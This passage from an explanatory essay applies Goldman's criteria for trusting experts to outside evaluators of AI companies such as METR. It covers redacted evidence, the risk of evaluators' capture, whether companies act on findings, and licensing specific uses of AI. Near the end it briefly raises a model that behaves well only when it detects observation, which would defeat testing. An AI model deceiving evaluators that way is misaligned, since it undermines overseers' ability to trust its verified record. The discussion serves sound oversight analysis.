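Hardwig's principle applies only if A has good reasons to trust B, and a novice may struggle to find any. Alvin Goldman took up this difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

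- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments, agreement and qualifications

A novice often cannot judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks a novice watching two experts argue may notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is fairly weak evidence that the first expert is right, because a good debater can be wrong.

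Some arguments about AI are easier for outsiders to judge. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the company had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. The clinic's doctors could assess those objections without knowing anything about machine learning, since patient surveys can have the same weaknesses. They could not assess everything, however, because in updating its review METR also used an internal review and some monitoring results that Anthropic had not made public.

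Agreement among experts is worth more when they reach their views independently. Suppose an assessor passes 95% of sound products and 20% of faulty ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a product is sound by

0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75

If the clinic had thought the assistant equally likely to be sound or faulty, it should now be 83% confident that the assistant is sound. A pass from a second, independent assessor with the same record would raise this to 96%. If the second assessor just copied the first, the clinic's confidence should stay at 83%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, so their agreement is no extra evidence that he is right. Model inspectors are more independent than that, but two teams that use the same public tests and the same language model to mark the answers may well make the same mistakes.

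The clinic can rely on qualifications for only part of the check. The hospital pharmacist's registration is good evidence that she can recognise a wrong dose, but not much evidence that she chose a fair sample of questions. Krywko reports that AI auditing as a whole has no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves. Other institutions' decisions to work with a checker can partly substitute for a formal qualification. For example, METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which presumably thinks it competent. Being chosen by the company under inspection is weaker evidence, because the company might have wanted someone lenient.

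### Inspectors who need an invitation

A layperson can ask about an expert's interests without understanding the subject, and Hardwig thought laypeople were entitled to ask. Suppose the firm's assessor hopes for repeat business, and so passes 99% of sound products and 60% of faulty ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that the product is sound by only 1.65, so the clinic should be 62% confident instead of 83%. Its disapproval is more convincing, however, because it fails faulty products 40 times as often as sound ones, whereas the stricter assessor failed them 16 times as often.

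METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR is unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed risks from the AI agents they use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which unpublished facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

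METR also lists several ways in which the pilot fell short of holding the companies to account:

- A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its unpublished information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
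- METR wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, so it challenged relatively few removals.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The silent exit is probably the most serious of these for a reader. If ten companies joined a scheme like this and the two with the worst problems left before the end, the public would see eight fairly reassuring results and never learn about the other two. Even if the pilot's findings are accurate for the four companies it names, those four may not be a fair sample of everyone who might have taken part.

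Leaving out a claim that the evidence does not support is normal good practice. It is a bias only if METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, and readers cannot check this. METR stands by its conclusions. Its openness about such compromises counts in its favour, because an inspector who hid them would look more independent without being so.

### A verdict without most of the evidence

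METR later did a more in-depth study at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing and staffing, which took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no money from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

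Anthropic had the right to remove any unpublished information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

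Readers of the assessment therefore depend on METR in the way Hardwig described. METR has seen the evidence, and readers have only METR's word that it was good. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster.

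That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give it, and an outsider cannot tell from the published text which is the case. One remedy would be to let someone else see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the removals as a condition of getting a report at all, but wants Congress to see everything. A second expert reader could then check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

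Some evidence suggests that METR has stayed independent despite its access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These are real disagreements, though an investor might be pleased to hear that a company is progressing faster than it said. The criticism in May is better evidence of independence, because no company benefits from hearing that its report does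 not support its conclusion.

### Badges, desks and friends

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to starting immediately. The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

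Amodei's case rests partly on the limits of what companies publish about themselves. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete.

Critics fear that evaluators who work inside a company will come to see it as their own. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the AI auditor who wants auditors to have access to people, said evaluators would get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who were almost their friends. Both also distrusted the companies' right to remove information. Edwards expects companies to decide what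 to remove on political and commercial grounds rather than technical ones.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that the free tokens METR receives are worth money, and that bank supervisors are backed by law, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

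The point about legal power seems the strongest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but any evaluator who works by invitation depends on the company to invite them again. A law could fix this by giving inspectors access that a company cannot withdraw. Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

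Capture, where evaluators grow too friendly with the staff whose work they check, is harder to assess because keeping the two apart also has a drawback. An evaluator who never meets the staff is less likely to go easy on them, but she may never hear about a test that somebody quietly dropped. Companies could reduce the risk by changing evaluators regularly and using several organisations at once, so that a team that had grown too friendly would have to explain why its conclusions differed from the others'.

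More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to meet at least five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
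2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies bring in more than one organisation, and let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can describe their methods, access and findings, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies may remove material only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
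4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own highly privileged staff see, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk candidly to staff one to one.

The Anthropic assessment met some of these conditions fairly well. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, took no payment, and reported that its team was not unanimous. It got more access than it expected, although the company could decline individual requests. The removals are harder to judge. Anthropic could reasonably call its research methods intellectual property, and might then satisfy the transparency condition while keeping most of the best evidence secret. So a company can accept the letter's terms and still give readers little evidence.

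The signatories include people from METR, Transluce and other organisations that could be hired or invited to do this work, so they have some stake in the conditions they agreed on. But the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies, and a layperson can understand the reason for each one without relying on the signatories' authority.

### When staff talk to inspectors

Candid conversations also depend on employees feeling safe. In a hypothetical example, an AI company dismisses an engineer a week after she spoke to an outside evaluator. The company says she broke its confidentiality rules, but she says she only answered the evaluator's questions, as her manager had asked her to.

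Outsiders could not settle this without knowing what she shared and what she had permission to share. Either account could make her colleagues cautious, and they may start telling the evaluator less before they learn who was right. The evaluator might then hear about fewer problems without realizing that anything was missing. It would help if inspectors reported whether they chose whom to interview, whether a manager was present, and what protection the staff had.

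### Track records

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, and he explained how the novice could check it. Few people may be able to follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens. Some findings about models can be checked in the same way. If an auditor says that fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers are unacceptable, the clinic can compare that figure with what its pharmacist finds when reading conversations over the next few months. Such a check may never be possible for a finding that a model has no hidden aims.

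A short record is weak evidence that an inspector is reliable. An inspector whose first ten verdicts were all right could still be wrong up to 26% of the time, by the same reasoning as for ten clean answers. If 95% of products were sound, an assessor who passed every one without examining it would be right 95% of the time, so the clinic should ask the firm's assessor how many products it has failed.

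An inspector's findings can also be correct but have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies act on outsiders' findings. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also led the paper on why black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

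Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it. The researchers documented some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

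Companies may have considered or acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that the study counted as having no response. A company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the fault. It might stay silent because the details would help attackers, because it already knew about the problem, or because it had good reasons to think the finding was wrong. Suppose the hospital pharmacist told the software firm about the children's doses, and the firm corrected its system prompt the next morning without telling anyone why. Under the study's definition, that would not count as a response.

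So the share of findings that led to a proper response could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154, it would be 57%. The study still matters to users, because they cannot rely on repairs they never hear about. Even a documented response does not prove that the repair worked. The researchers suggest formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drugs and finance. The clinic could do something similar on a small scale by asking the hospital pharmacist to test the next version on those of her questions that the current one failed.

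### Experts whose minds nobody can inspect

A different reply to the clinic's worries is that people already rely on minds they cannot inspect. Patients let surgeons operate on them without a theory of how surgeons think. Konrad and colleagues build a case for licensing AI on this practice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Society lets doctors and other experts make dangerous decisions without understanding the mental processes behind each one.
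2. This is reasonable because institutions test the experts' performance, limit what they may do, watch their results, and can take away their permission.
3. Institutions could do the same for a particular use of a language model.
4. So it can be reasonable to rely on a model that nobody fully understands, provided that such institutions are in place.

They call the opposite view, that whether anyone may use a model should depend on understanding its internals, the "open-box fallacy". They propose that an institution license a specific use, such as answering questions about 20 medicines at a clinic, rather than a model in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the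 right solution.

Konrad and colleagues set six conditions for a licence. For the clinic's assistant, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the clinic could require |
|---|---|
| A defined area of use | The assistant answers questions about 20 named medicines and passes on the rest |
| An independent check | A pharmacist from outside the firm marks a random sample of answers |
| Monitoring | Somebody reads a sample of real conversations every week |
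| A responsible party | The contract names who answers for a dangerous reply |
| A way to complain | A patient can reach a person who will look into a reply and explain it |
| Withdrawal | A named member of staff switches the assistant off after an agreed number of dangerous replies |

Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

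VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the firm meets every condition except the last, the average is 83%, but VC is 0 and the assistant gets no licence. This rule is sensible for the clinic because excellent test results would offer little reassurance if nobody had the authority to switch the assistant off.

How well the analogy with surgeons works depends partly on liability. A surgeon has a name, a registration number and usually an insurer. If the father follows a bad reply about paracetamol, the clinic could blame the firm, the firm could blame the provider, and he might be unable to hold any of them liable. Konrad and colleagues propose naming one accountable party for each use, which lawyers could arrange without any progress in AI research.

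A bigger problem is that the provider can replace a model in an afternoon, while a surgeon changes little in the month after her final examination. Examiners can also leave a surgeon's easy skills untested once she has shown the hard ones, which would not be safe with a language model. A model's licence would have to cover less than a surgeon's and lapse when the model, the prompt or the leaflets changed.

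A surgeon may practise for 30 years, and few models stay in service for more than a small fraction of that, but a model could build up a long record quickly if somebody marked enough of its answers. If 40 clinics each sent the assistant 50 questions a day, it would answer 2,000 in a day. A pharmacist who took 20 calls a day would need 100 working days to answer as many. However, one fault in the assistant would affect all 40 clinics at once, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief about retinoids mostly harms her own patients.

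Professional discipline is the safeguard that carries over least well to language models. A doctor trains for years under seniors who see how she behaves when she is tired or out of her depth, and she knows she could lose her livelihood. A model has no career to protect, so any penalty must fall on the companies behind it. That might make the companies more careful, but it would not make the model stop and ask for help.

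Konrad and colleagues also accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. If a model behaved well only when it detected that it was being observed, its examination results and its record might both look excellent, so verified performance may not be enough to rule out deception. Verified performance comes much closer to being enough for a medicines assistant, because the more common danger is an honest-looking mistake that a pharmacist can recognise.

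By this argument, the clinic does not have to wait until somebody can explain the model's weights. But it does need institutions that mostly do not exist yet for products like this, and monitoring is patchy even where medicine already has a licensing system. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 of them (9%) had documents that included a prospective study of the device after its release.

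### Reading a report without being an expert

The staff can learn quite a lot from the clinic's two reports without judging the technical work, by looking for who paid, what access the inspector had, what the company removed, and what nobody tested. Untested areas are the easiest to overlook, because authors tend to describe what they did. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, for instance, METR did not try out the company's unreleased models. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to do so, and worked from records and interviews. That was a reasonable way to study the pace of research, but a reader would be wrong to assume that METR had tested how those models behave.

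In the invented case, the staff might find this:

| | The firm's assessor | The hospital pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| **Who paid** | The firm, whatever the result | Nobody |
| **Access** | The finished assistant and its system prompt, for two days | An ordinary patient account, for one evening |
| **What the firm removed** | A page headed "Known limitations" | Nothing, because it did not see the report first |
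| **What was left untested** | Children's doses, and any language except English | Everything except children's doses |

If a report does not answer one of these questions, the staff can ask its author. An author who says only that she had "full access" should be able to say whether she could run the finished assistant, read its instructions and choose her own questions. An author may refuse to answer because she signed a confidentiality agreement, so a refusal does not prove that the inspection was bad, but the staff should then assume the less favourable answer.

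The table also suggests that the two reports do not conflict, because the pharmacist asked only about children and the assessor never asked about them. The clinic could believe both reports, have the firm send every question about a child to its own pharmacist, and ask to see the missing page before signing anything.
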